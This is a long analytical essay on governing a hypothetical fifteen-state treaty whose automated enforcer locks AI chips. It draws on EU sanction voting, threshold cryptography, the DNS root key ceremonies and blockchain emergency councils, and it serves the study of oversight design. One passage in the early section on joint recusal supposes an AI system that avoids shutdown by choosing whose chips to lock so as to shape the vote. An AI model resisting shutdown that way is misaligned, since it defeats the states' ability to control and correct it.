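If the treaty's enforcer ran until ten of the fifteen states voted to stop it, two cheating states would gain little from agreeing to shield each other, because they would still need eight more votes. If the enforcer instead stopped unless every state but the accused agreed to continue, one ally would be enough to stop it. Joint recusal, which bars every state whose chips are locked from voting on any lock, would then look attractive.

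Joint recusal could be disastrous, however, if the enforcer is faulty. Suppose the bad software update affects a type of chip that Westland and five other states have installed, and the enforcer locks the chips of all six. Ten of the fifteen states would be willing to stop it, but six of those ten are the victims, who can no longer vote. Of the nine states left, four would vote to stop and five would refuse, and a two-thirds majority requires six votes. Each new mistake would also remove a voter who knew about the fault. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown could choose which states vote by deciding whose chips to lock. If the treaty uses joint recusal at all, it should exclude only states whose breach a human tribunal has confirmed.

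### Penalties that pass unless a majority objects

France and Germany had protected each other years before Hungary and Poland did. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003 both were over the limit, and the Commission wanted the Council to move each of them a step closer to a fine. The twelve euro countries had 70 weighted votes, but the accused country could not vote on its own case. Without Germany's ten there were 60, and a decision needed 40. France had ten votes, so it needed partners with eleven more to protect Germany, and Germany could do the same for France. Each opposed action against the other, enough other countries joined them, and the finance ministers put both cases on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that suspension in 2004 but ordered no penalty.

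After the euro area's debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for fines. Under the reforms of 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. The usual fine was 0.2% of GDP. Unlike the WTO's reverse consensus, the EU's rule lets a large majority overrule the Commission. But two countries like France and Germany can no longer block fines against each other without persuading most of the rest.

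The rules were tested in July 2016, when the Council agreed with the Commission that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. That decision obliged the Commission to make a recommendation on fines, which at the usual rate would have been roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the economic circumstances and the two countries' efforts at reform. The zero fines took effect in August.

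The reverse vote worked as written, but in favour of leniency. Finance ministers who wanted to punish Spain would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's recommendation. Because the rule makes any Commission proposal hard to overturn, governments now had reason to lobby the commissioners instead of one another. The German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, an advocate of strict budgets, reportedly phoned some commissioners to ask for leniency towards Spain. Two months earlier the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said that France received leeway on its deficit "because it is France".

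The Commission's leniency may have done no harm. Portugal's deficit fell to about 2% of GDP that same year, and Spain left the deficit procedure in 2019. A fine would also have enlarged the deficits it was meant to punish. But no euro country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by the end of 2025, even though several had gone over the limit for years. The fines the EU did collect under the 2011 rules, from Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018, were for misreported statistics and were approved by an ordinary vote. In 2024 the EU cut the usual deficit fine to 0.05% of GDP for each half-year, partly in the hope that the Commission would be more willing to propose it.

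Northland would have no commissioners to lobby if an enforcer locked chips whenever meter readings passed a limit, but the operators would still make choices with the same effect, such as how much error to allow in a reading or which training runs count as medical research. Northland would lobby them for a generous margin long before it broke the cap, and there would be no recorded vote. The exception for unusual circumstances let the Commission propose fines of zero in 2016. The treaty needs some exceptions, because Westland's hospitals would be in trouble without them, but it should require the operators to publish each one with its reasons and let eight states cancel it.

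### Sanctions on Russia, renewed every six months

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, of which around €193 billion was at Euroclear, a clearing house in Belgium. All 27 members had to approve renewing these sanctions every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing (Cook 2025, *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets*).

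Hungary made use of this in January 2025, when it held up a renewal until the Commission gave a written assurance about the security of Hungary's energy supplies. In March it demanded that certain people be removed from the EU's blacklist, and the other governments agreed to drop several, including Russia's sports minister. These concessions were modest, and every renewal went through. A refusal would probably have lost Hungary a great deal of goodwill. The other governments worried more about a refusal at a decisive moment. They wanted to use Russia's frozen assets to support a large loan to Ukraine, and Russia would have recovered the money if a single renewal had failed.

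On 12 December 2025 the Council changed the rule by using Article 122 of the EU's second main treaty, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. It banned transfers of the Russian central bank's assets, with 25 states in favour and two against (LaPresse, 2025). The new freeze has no expiry date. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) lists three conditions for ending it: Russia must end the war, Russia must pay Ukraine reparations, and Russia's actions must no longer seriously threaten Europe's economy. The Commission reviews the measure every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

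Before the switch, one state out of 27 could end the freeze by withholding its consent. Now the Commission must propose ending it, and at least 15 states with 65% of the population must vote in favor. Like the old UN sanctions on Iraq, the freeze has no end date, but no single government can keep it going against the wishes of all the others.

Orbán called the step unlawful, and Fico warned that using the assets could endanger American peace efforts. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta raised a more awkward objection. They put a statement in the minutes that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy (Kreilinger, *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025), although Belgium still voted for the decision. Some legal scholars argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that the Council exceeded its powers because the freeze is still foreign policy. The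 Council answers that money returned to Russia would pay for more sabotage and a longer war, which would damage Europe's economy. That is probably true, but a government could justify many foreign policy decisions by their effect on the economy.

Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026)). One of its complaints is that the Council acted by qualified majority (Kyiv Post's *Bank of Russia Challenges EU Sovereign Asset Freeze in EU Court* (2026)). In May 2026 the bank brought a second case, against the rules for the Ukraine loan, which allow the EU to use the frozen assets to service the debt (Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* (2026)).

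Kreilinger expected the switch to provoke vetoes on other matters, since the countries that lost this vote could still veto wherever unanimity applied. The EU avoided the problem for the loan itself by using a procedure that lets willing states go ahead without the rest. When the governments voted in January 2026 to send that decision to the Parliament, Hungary abstained and all the others voted in favour (Council of the EU, *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation*, 2026).

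### Who decides which threshold applies

Once a treaty has two thresholds, a majority that cannot reach the higher one will try to present its decision as one that needs only the lower. The previous section suggested eight votes to correct how the enforcer reads a clause and ten to shut it down. With seven allies, Northland could pass a "correction" that makes the enforcer ignore all readings from a common type of meter. The enforcer would keep running but detect nothing. The honest states could do the same to a faulty enforcer when they are two votes short of shutting it down, and they would feel as justified as the 25 governments did in December 2025.

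Somebody must have the power to settle disputes over such a label. In June 2024 a committee barred Hungary from voting on how to spend profits from the frozen Russian assets, because Hungary had earlier abstained on allocating the money. Hungary sued, arguing that the committee had broken the voting rules. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful, because EU courts have almost no jurisdiction over foreign policy (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026)). Hungary can appeal on points of law.

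The fifteen states' treaty tribunal would need explicit authority to decide who may vote and which threshold applies, and it would have to rule within days. Until it rules, the stricter threshold should apply to anything that would weaken enforcement. A short pause could be an exception, so that the engineers can look at Westland's meters without waiting for a legal opinion.

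## The internet's root key and other split keys

When EU ministers vote, officials have to count the votes and decide who may take part, and Hungary went to court over one such decision. Cryptography can remove the need for a count. The fifteen states could split a secret key so that any ten of them together could sign a shutdown order, but no smaller group could. The chips would carry out any order with a valid signature. The states would still have to keep their pieces of the key safe.

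### Splitting a secret with a straight line

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 13, and draws the line

y = 42 + 13x

The first holder receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 55. The second receives 68 and the third 81. The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives. Holders 1 and 2 can extend the line back to x = 0 by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 55 − 68 = 42. Holders 2 and 3 get the same answer from 3 × 68 − 2 × 81.

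A single holder learns almost nothing about the secret. Holder 2 knows that the secret plus twice the slope is 68, but every slope gives a different secret. Because the slope is a whole number, Holder 2 can tell only that the secret is even. Real systems prevent this leak by keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible secret equally likely.

Higher thresholds need curves instead of lines. A threshold of k uses

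y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + ... + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. For ten of fifteen, the dealer would hand out fifteen points on a curve of degree nine. A large state with five votes would get five points.

### Rebuilding a key, or signing without it

The simplest way to use the shares is to put them back together. Two holders type in their numbers, and a computer works out 42 and signs with it. The whole key is then briefly in one machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep a copy.

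With a multisignature, each of the fifteen states has its own ordinary key, so there is no shared key to copy. The chips store the fifteen matching public keys, which can check signatures but not make them, and accept an order once it has ten valid signatures.

A threshold signature scheme splits one key among several holders, who can sign without ever assembling it. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, does this for Schnorr signatures, a common type. To make an ordinary Schnorr signature, the signer picks a secret one-time number r, computes a public number c, called the challenge, from the message and a disguised form of r, and publishes r + c × s, where s is the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that sum, but nobody can work back to s without knowing r.

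Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign an order whose challenge is 5, using the one-time numbers 6 and 4. They multiply their shares, 55 and 68, by 2 and −1, the multipliers from the recovery formula. Holder 1 computes 6 + 5 × (2 × 55) = 556, and holder 2 computes 4 − 5 × 68 = −336, for a total of 220. A single signer with the key 42 and the one-time number 10 would get the same total, since 10 + 5 × 42 = 220, yet neither holder has seen the key. In the full protocol, each holder commits in advance to two one-time numbers and ties them to the message and the list of signers. Without these steps, an attacker who ran several signing sessions at once could combine the answers into a forgery.

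The holders can also create a key without a dealer. Each draws a random line, gives every other holder one point on it, and adds up the points they receive. The sum of the lines is also a line, and its height at zero is the key, which nobody has ever known.

| | Rebuilt key | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole key ever in one place? | Yes, at each use | There is no shared key | No, if the holders create it jointly |
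| What the chips check | One signature | Ten signatures against a list of fifteen keys | One signature |
| Can the chips tell who signed? | No | Yes | No |
| What changes when a holder leaves | The shares | The list in every chip | The shares |

Whether the chips can tell who signed affects two rules from the earlier cases. Under a multisignature, the treaty can have the chips ignore Northland's signature while Northland stands accused. Under a threshold signature, Northland's share works like any other, so recusal would depend on the other states refusing to sign with it. But a threshold signature protects better against bribery because it hides who signed, as a secret ballot does, although the signers themselves know who took part. It also hides from the public which governments ended enforcement.

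Neither kind of signature can record a vote against a shutdown, so a state that stays silent is counted as refusing. To make the enforcer stop when states stay silent, the rules would have to require them to sign a new permission at regular intervals, as some proposals for AI chips do.

### Replacing shares

Holders can leave or join without changing the public key. To refresh their shares, the holders add a new line that passes through zero, for example y = 4x. The shares 55, 68 and 81 become 59, 76 and 93, and the secret is still 42. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret, since 2 × 55 − 76 is 34. In practice each holder contributes a random slope, so nobody knows the total. If holder 3 is leaving, the others refresh without it.

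A newcomer needs its own point on the new line. At x = 4 the line has a height of 110, which holders 1 and 2 can compute as 3 × 76 − 2 × 59. They add random amounts to their terms that cancel out in the sum, so the newcomer learns only the total. The holders can use a similar method to move to a curve of a different degree, which changes the threshold.

Refreshing the shares protects against a thief who collects them slowly. Suppose each of fifteen shares has a 5% chance a year of being copied unnoticed. If the states never refresh, the chance that a thief has ten shares after twenty years is about 54%. If they refresh every year, it is about one in 200 million, because the thief has to copy all ten within the same year. These figures assume independent thefts, but a flaw in software that all fifteen governments use could expose every share in one day.

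Refreshing also depends on holders deleting their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. If ten states keep copies of their old shares, they can still sign after leaving the treaty until the key is replaced, because refreshing does not change the key.

Multisignature keys cannot be refreshed in this way. A leaked key stays useful to a thief until whoever checks the signatures replaces the matching public key, as Porechna notes in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026).

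### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could compute a Schnorr signer's secret key from the public key. According to Porechna, an American executive order in June 2026 directed federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Chips that store a public key today may still be in use then.

FROST works because the signing formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the partial answers add up to the right total. One family of approved quantum-resistant signatures relies on hash functions, which scramble their input. The hash of a sum is not the sum of the hashes, so the holders would have to compute the hash jointly without revealing their shares, and Porechna calls the overhead prohibitive. A second family, built on mathematical structures called lattices, is easier to split, but threshold versions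 are still at the research stage.

A multisignature avoids the problem because each state signs alone with whatever scheme it likes. Porechna, of EternaX Labs, proposes adding a second check. For each order, the holders would use their shares to compute a one-time seal, k₁x + k₂, where x is a number derived from the order and k₁ and k₂ are secrets that no holder knows. A thief with ten signing keys but no shares could not produce the seal. The states would have to prepare a stock of single-use secrets in advance, and every chip would need a program to check the seals. Since shutdown orders are rare, the stock could be small.

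The changeover would be the most dangerous time. Suppose six states outside Northland's group still use the old signature scheme, and Northland has a quantum computer that can forge it. Northland could add six forged signatures to the four real ones from its own group, for a total of ten.

### The cryptologists who locked themselves out

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not read the result of its officer election because one trustee, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his part of the decryption key. The association elects its officers online with a system called Helios, which encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three so that no two could collude. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association decided to vote again with a threshold of two out of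 three. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner.

heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptologists had evidently thought collusion much more likely than a lost key. Readers of Schneier's blog soon pointed out that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old one prevented. One reader suggested requiring three of five keys, which would tolerate two lost keys and still stop two dishonest trustees.

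A k-of-n rule survives n − k lost keys and k − 1 stolen ones. The table assumes that each key independently has a 2% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft. A colluding trustee's key counts as stolen.

| Rule | Lost keys it survives | Stolen keys it survives | Chance that too few keys remain | Chance that a thief has enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
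| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.000006% | 0.026% |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.026% | 0.000006% |

Lost keys therefore argue for a lower threshold and stolen keys for a higher one, and both narrow the range of workable thresholds in the reactor section. If thieves take t keys from honest states and l willing states lose theirs, the range becomes

c + t < k ≤ n − b − l

With two stolen keys and two lost ones, the earlier range of 5 to 10 shrinks to just 7 and 8.

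The association could hold its election again, but if a shutdown needed signatures from all fifteen states and one had lost its key, the states could not stop a faulty enforcer. They also could not lower the threshold if that took all fifteen signatures.

### The key at the top of the internet

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Many of its answers carry signatures that let a computer tell a genuine address from a forged one. Each signature depends on a key that another key has signed, and the chain ends at a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages the root key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

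Identical devices hold the root key at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, officials and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony in which they use the root key to sign the next three months' working keys. They follow a published script, and anyone can watch online.

Two groups of volunteers share control, with different thresholds. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven crypto officers to switch on the device. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild that key. None of these volunteers may come from ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that runs the working keys. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen current officers (seven for each site), seven recovery shareholders and twelve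 people in reserve.

Officers have to turn up every few months or the signatures would run out, so a low threshold is sensible for signing. Rebuilding the backup key should almost never happen, and anyone who did it in secret and also stole a backup could sign without the officers, so that job needs a higher threshold.

IANA's policy also treats the loss of two to four recovery shares differently from the loss of more than four, probably because anyone who found five missing shares could rebuild the key.

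#### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing a lock when one of the safes would not open. The lock showed that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not move. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by IANA's head (Davies 2020), reports that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and that the ceremony took place four days late. It was the first delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Nobody had lost a key and every officer was willing, but the ceremony was delayed by a part that no threshold covered, as in the reactors whose breakers stuck after the sensors had voted correctly.

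Two months later the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's board warned of a high risk of widespread outages if too few people could attend (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). The officers lived far apart to make collusion harder, but Davies observed that the distance also made recovery harder.

ICANN's solution showed how much the threshold depended on ICANN's restraint. The officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes in ICANN's safe, and each officer keeps only a mechanical key to a box (RIPE NCC described the arrangement that April). The policy gives every card the same PIN, 11223344. ICANN had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned, so it could have drilled the others and used the cards without their holders. When Davies mentioned drilling as an option on a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) replied that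 using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

ICANN instead asked four officers to send their box keys to four staff members in Los Angeles. On 23 April, seven people in the room performed the ceremony while the officers took part online. The officers had consented, which made this much better than drilling the boxes open, but for one afternoon ICANN's staff controlled more than enough cards to use the key.

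The ceremony's designers had accepted this possibility. Davies says they mainly wanted to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key once it knows the key has been misused. That reasoning is weaker for the fifteen states. If Northland uses stolen keys to stop the enforcer, everyone will notice at once, but Northland may finish its training run before anyone can restart the enforcer.

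The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, in case nobody could meet again. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that this removed the need for another ceremony in 2020. ICANN kept the extra signatures locked away and released them a quarter at a time. If the enforcer needed regular signatures to operate, a similar reserve would keep it running through a crisis. But whoever guarded the reserve could also keep a faulty system running after the states had refused to sign again.

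#### Replacing the root key

Computers that check the signatures, called resolvers, store a copy of the root's public key, so changing the key means updating machines worldwide. ICANN has done this twice, in 2018 and 2026. It published the latest key on 11 January 2025 and waited 21 months before signing with it. Many resolvers adopt a new root key automatically once they have seen it for thirty days, and ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had done so.

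The switch came on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, despite reports of trouble on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). In Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, one administrator said that older servers had stopped finding signed domains and e-mail had piled up. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, exactly two years after it published the new one. It then intends to create a key of a different type in 2027, though a quantum computer could break that type too.

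In an emergency ICANN would have to move much faster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats theft and loss of the key differently. If a thief copies the key, ICANN still has it and can sign a notice revoking it. If ICANN loses the key, it cannot sign that notice, resolvers have no automatic way to accept a replacement, and their operators should add the new key by hand. Either way, ICANN aims to publish a temporary key within 48 hours, but operators must have at least thirty days to install it.

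The same would be true of the treaty's chips. If the fifteen states lost too many keys, they could not send a message that the chips would accept, and engineers might have to visit every data centre, including Northland's. The states could reduce this risk by storing a second public key in each chip from the start. Davies raised a similar idea for the root and noted that the spare must not be exposed to the same disasters as the first key. The states should therefore keep the shares of the spare private key in different buildings, and preferably with different people.

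### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid order proves only that somebody used ten keys. Northland may have threatened to cut off a government's gas, or a forged engineering report may have misled all ten keyholders. One organization may also hold several of the keys. Blockchain thieves have exploited both deceived signers and concentrated keys. The root ceremonies address part of this problem. Outside witnesses watch each step and can object, and the officers must stay in the room as long as the device is switched on.

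Copying is harder to rule out. Each recovery shareholder has to prove once a year that they still have their share, but this doesn't show whether anyone has copied it. Sealed bags and devices that never release a key make copying harder for a thief, but the holder may be the one who wants a copy. Southland could give Northland a copy of its key years before Northland cheats, and nobody would know until somebody used it. Southland could then claim that thieves had taken the key. A state that wants to keep Westland's chips locked could claim that it has lost its own key.

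The treaty could require each government to confirm its signature in public within a day, which would make such stories harder to tell. It could also require states to keep their keys in devices that other parties have inspected, in a room where several parties must be present to sign. But the state hosting the room could then keep the others out.

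## Blockchain emergency councils: who may pause an automatic system

Split keys already control automatic systems that hold billions of dollars. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers that check one another's work, so its users don't have to trust any single company. Some blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. These programs apply their rules to everyone, including a thief who has found a flaw in the code. Many projects therefore give a named group the power to step in, much as the fifteen states would hold the keys to an enforcer.

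### Nine signatures out of twelve

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Holders of its ARB tokens form the Arbitrum DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) and vote on changes, with one vote per token. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out the powers of a Security Council of twelve elected members. Nine of them can change the software immediately, but only in a "true security emergency", and they must publish a report afterwards. Nine can also make routine changes, which take effect after waiting periods totaling about 18 days, giving users who object time to withdraw their money.

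Routine changes once needed only seven signatures, according to a proposal on the voting site Tally. The DAO later raised the number to nine, and the security firm ChainSecurity audited the change. The lower threshold made some sense, because a delay gives others time to catch a mistake.

A high threshold does the most harm in an emergency. Suppose each member independently has an 80% chance of being reachable within a few hours. At least nine of the twelve would be available 79% of the time, and at least seven 98% of the time. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks members to take part in drills and to be spread across organizations and time zones. Spreading members out makes the council harder to capture, but it also means that at least one member is usually asleep.

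The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organization or group. An action needs nine of the twelve members, so four refusals block it and three colleagues cannot veto it alone. Each election fills only half the council, so a coalition that won all six seats in one election could block actions but not approve them alone. The fifteen states could similarly limit any alliance to five key holders if a shutdown required ten, but they would have to agree on what counts as an alliance, and Northland's gas customers would deny belonging to one.

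Nine members can remove a colleague. A vacancy doesn't reduce the number of signatures required, so with three seats empty, every remaining member would have a veto.

### Three emergencies in 2026

On 18 April 2026, thieves believed to be North Korean took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service that operates on several blockchains, and moved part of the money to Arbitrum. Two or three days later (accounts differ on the date), Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 Ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $70 million. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed the software so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. The council moved the money to an address that only a further governance action can unlock, then restored the original software.

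The second emergency was a flaw in the voting system. An outsider could have removed the permission that let the link between Arbitrum and Ethereum deliver token holders' decisions, leaving the holders able to vote but unable to carry out major changes. Nobody had exploited the flaw. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's second *Security Council Emergency Action* report (2026), members were warned early on 22 May and the flaw was repaired on the evening of 24 May, about 66 hours later. Signing took only the last 40 minutes. Most of the delay came from reviewing the problem and preparing the fix, which a lower threshold would not have shortened much. This is a useful precedent for an enforcer because a group with separate access to the software was able to repair a broken voting system.

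The third followed the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October, a record according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). The theft began at 20:05 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). About four hours later, the council froze 8,426 Ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth roughly $31 million at the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Tether and Circle, which issue digital dollars and can freeze them on their own authority, had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

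| Decision after the Binance theft | Who had to agree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze digital dollars | The company that issued them | About 1 hour |
| Freeze the funds on Arbitrum | 9 of 12 council members | About 4 hours |
| Return those funds to Binance | ARB holders | About 49 days, as Binance estimated |

蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) gives the 49-day estimate. Returning the frozen funds to Binance requires more votes for than against, and at least 150 million tokens cast in favour or as abstentions. By 2 December, 160.6 million had been cast in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later, and the funds could not move for at least 18 days after that.

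The emergency rules do not specify how many members signed beyond the required nine. They also set no expiry for a freeze, so the money stays frozen if too few token holders vote. The October freeze also took 74.6 million votes away from the thief, about half the minimum turnout. Few people will mind, but a council could use the same power to take votes from an honest opponent before a ballot.

### What counts as an emergency

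Critics of the April freeze mostly accepted the result but worried about future freezes. The council had published no criteria, so several critics asked on the foundation's forum when it may impose a freeze, who can request one and what prevents abuse. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, noted that the council had shown it could impersonate any address.

Most of them did not mention a narrower problem, which is that the council was using a power meant for faults to decide who should have the money. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability in a chain that the DAO governs. In April and October, the thieves had stolen from someone else and Arbitrum was working as designed, though the constitution's wording is loose enough to cover a freeze. The fifteen states could face the same problem if key holders who may stop a faulty enforcer began stopping it whenever they disliked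 a correct result.

In *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026), the investor Haseeb Qureshi defends the freeze, saying "Decentralization is not a suicide pact". Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, replies that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is not neutral. Capozzalo and Russo want triggers that the public can check in advance. They also want token holders to vote within a fixed time, and the freeze to be reversed automatically if that vote fails.

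The last part would have been risky in April, because a low turnout would have returned the money to the thieves. It suits a pause in enforcement better, since reversing the pause would only let the enforcer resume.

A vote beforehand was hardly an option. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that built Arbitrum, told Parameter that consulting the token holders would have meant consulting North Korea. The fifteen states will have less need for secrecy, because Northland will already know that its chips are locked. Secrecy would still matter if they wanted to investigate a suspected fault without alerting the AI system.

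### A shutdown that a minority can trigger

MakerDAO, the organization behind the digital currency Dai, built a shutdown that a small minority could trigger. Users created Dai by depositing other assets as security, and holders of a token called MKR voted on the rules. Any holder could also permanently give up MKR by sending it to a shutdown contract. Once the contract held enough MKR, the system could stop issuing Dai, fix the prices of the deposits and let people exchange their Dai for a share of the deposits. The system could not be restarted, so people who wanted the service back would have had to launch a new one.

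A minority of token holders needed the power to shut the system down because a hostile majority could have voted to take the deposits. Votes took effect after a delay, which gave the minority time to act. Triggering a shutdown meant giving up tokens, and the minority would have had little hope of getting them back, since the majority controlled any refund. Its remaining option was to start a copy of the system that restored its tokens and cancelled the attackers'. If the shutdown was a response to a software fault instead, the other holders could vote to compensate those who had given up tokens.

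MakerDAO's threshold for an emergency shutdown was 50,000 MKR when the system started in 2019, about 5% of all the tokens. Holders later raised it to 75,000 and then past 100,000, because a low threshold might let someone pay to shut down a healthy system, perhaps after betting that its tokens would fall in price. At $1,000 a token, 50,000 MKR cost $50 million, a small sum compared with the billions of dollars later deposited in the system. The threshold also had to stay well below half of the tokens, or other holders could not have used it against a hostile majority.

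Five per cent of fifteen states is less than one state, so a similar rule would let Northland end the treaty alone. The rule's purpose still matters, because the earlier examples assume that a supermajority can be trusted. Suppose ten states change the enforcer's rules so that it locks only the other five's chips. The five would not have the ten votes needed to stop it. The treaty could let each state disconnect its own chips after, say, six months' notice, and let the others stop selling it new ones. This would protect the five without letting them switch off enforcement for everybody, but Northland could also leave this way if it accepted the delay and the possible loss of new chips.

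### Few to pause, many to restart

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, let a small group called the pause guardian stop new loans, but only a vote of token holders could lift the pause. The guardian could not stop people from withdrawing deposits or repaying debts, which limited the harm a needless pause could do.

If the pause lasts until a larger group lifts it, the small group can in effect veto a restart. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, addressed this problem with a council that can only cancel proposals. According to ENS DAO, four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal that token holders have already approved. The council exists because voter turnout is low relative to the money the token holders control, so an attacker could buy enough votes to take it.

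ENS DAO concedes that an attacker who controlled the council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council. As a safeguard, anyone can remove the council's power after two years. ENS DAO chose to require four of eight signers to balance ease of coordination with protection against compromised signers.

Lido, a service that pools deposits of Ether, limited its committee further. The committee could pause withdrawals once, for a few days, and then could not do so again until token holders renewed its power. Because the pause expired automatically and the committee could not simply call another, it could not stop withdrawals for long on its own.

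The fifteen states could combine these limits. Suppose that m states together can pause the enforcer for seven days, and that each state may join only one pause a year. If a group has c members, it can pause for

7 × (c / m, rounded down) days a year

Northland and its three firm allies make four. In Westland's case, ten states are willing to help.

| States needed for a pause | Days a year Northland's group can obtain | Days a year Westland's ten can obtain |
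|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 70 |
| 2 | 14 | 35 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 14 |

The total pause time per year matters more than the length of the longest pause, because a training run can save its progress and continue during the next pause. Requiring three states for a pause looks reasonable here. Westland gets up to three weeks to persuade ten states to vote for a full shutdown, and Northland gets one week of illegal computing. Requiring five would stop Northland's group unless another state joined by mistake. On the assumptions in the reactor section, at least one of the eleven honest states would make that mistake 43% of the time.

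These limits depend on Northland having few allies. If it had six, three could call a pause and the other three could call a second. A refundable deposit, adapted from MakerDAO, could discourage this. A state that joined a pause would give up part of its computing allowance for the year and recover it if engineers found a fault. The deposit would have to be worth more than a week of forbidden training, or it would not deter Northland.

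A pause could also cover only part of the system. If it released only the chips the complaint concerned, Westland's hospitals would get their software back without lifting restrictions on anyone else.

### Five keys, one company

In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million from the Ronin network, which served the online game Axie Infinity. Moving money out required five of nine keys. Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, held four. A fifth key belonged to a separate organization, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission. Breaking into one company, Sky Mavis, was therefore enough to get the five keys needed.

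Ronin treated the thefts as ordinary payments because the signatures were valid. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. Ronin then raised the requirement from five keys to eight, so Sky Mavis could no longer meet it with its own four keys and one borrowed key. Under the new rule, losing any two keys would also halt withdrawals.

A system's real threshold is the smallest number of separate parties that together control enough keys to act. Suppose ten of the fifteen states must sign a shutdown, and small governments pay contractors to store their keys. If one contractor stores four keys and two others store three each, an attacker could stop enforcement by breaking into those three contractors. The same dependence could block a justified shutdown, because six missing signatures are enough to prevent one, and an outage at the first contractor and either of the others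 would remove seven keys.

The treaty could limit how many keys any contractor may store, and inspectors could check the contracts and access permissions each year. They would probably find some of the temporary favours that nobody had cancelled, but they would be less likely to detect an ambassador who signs whatever Northland sends.

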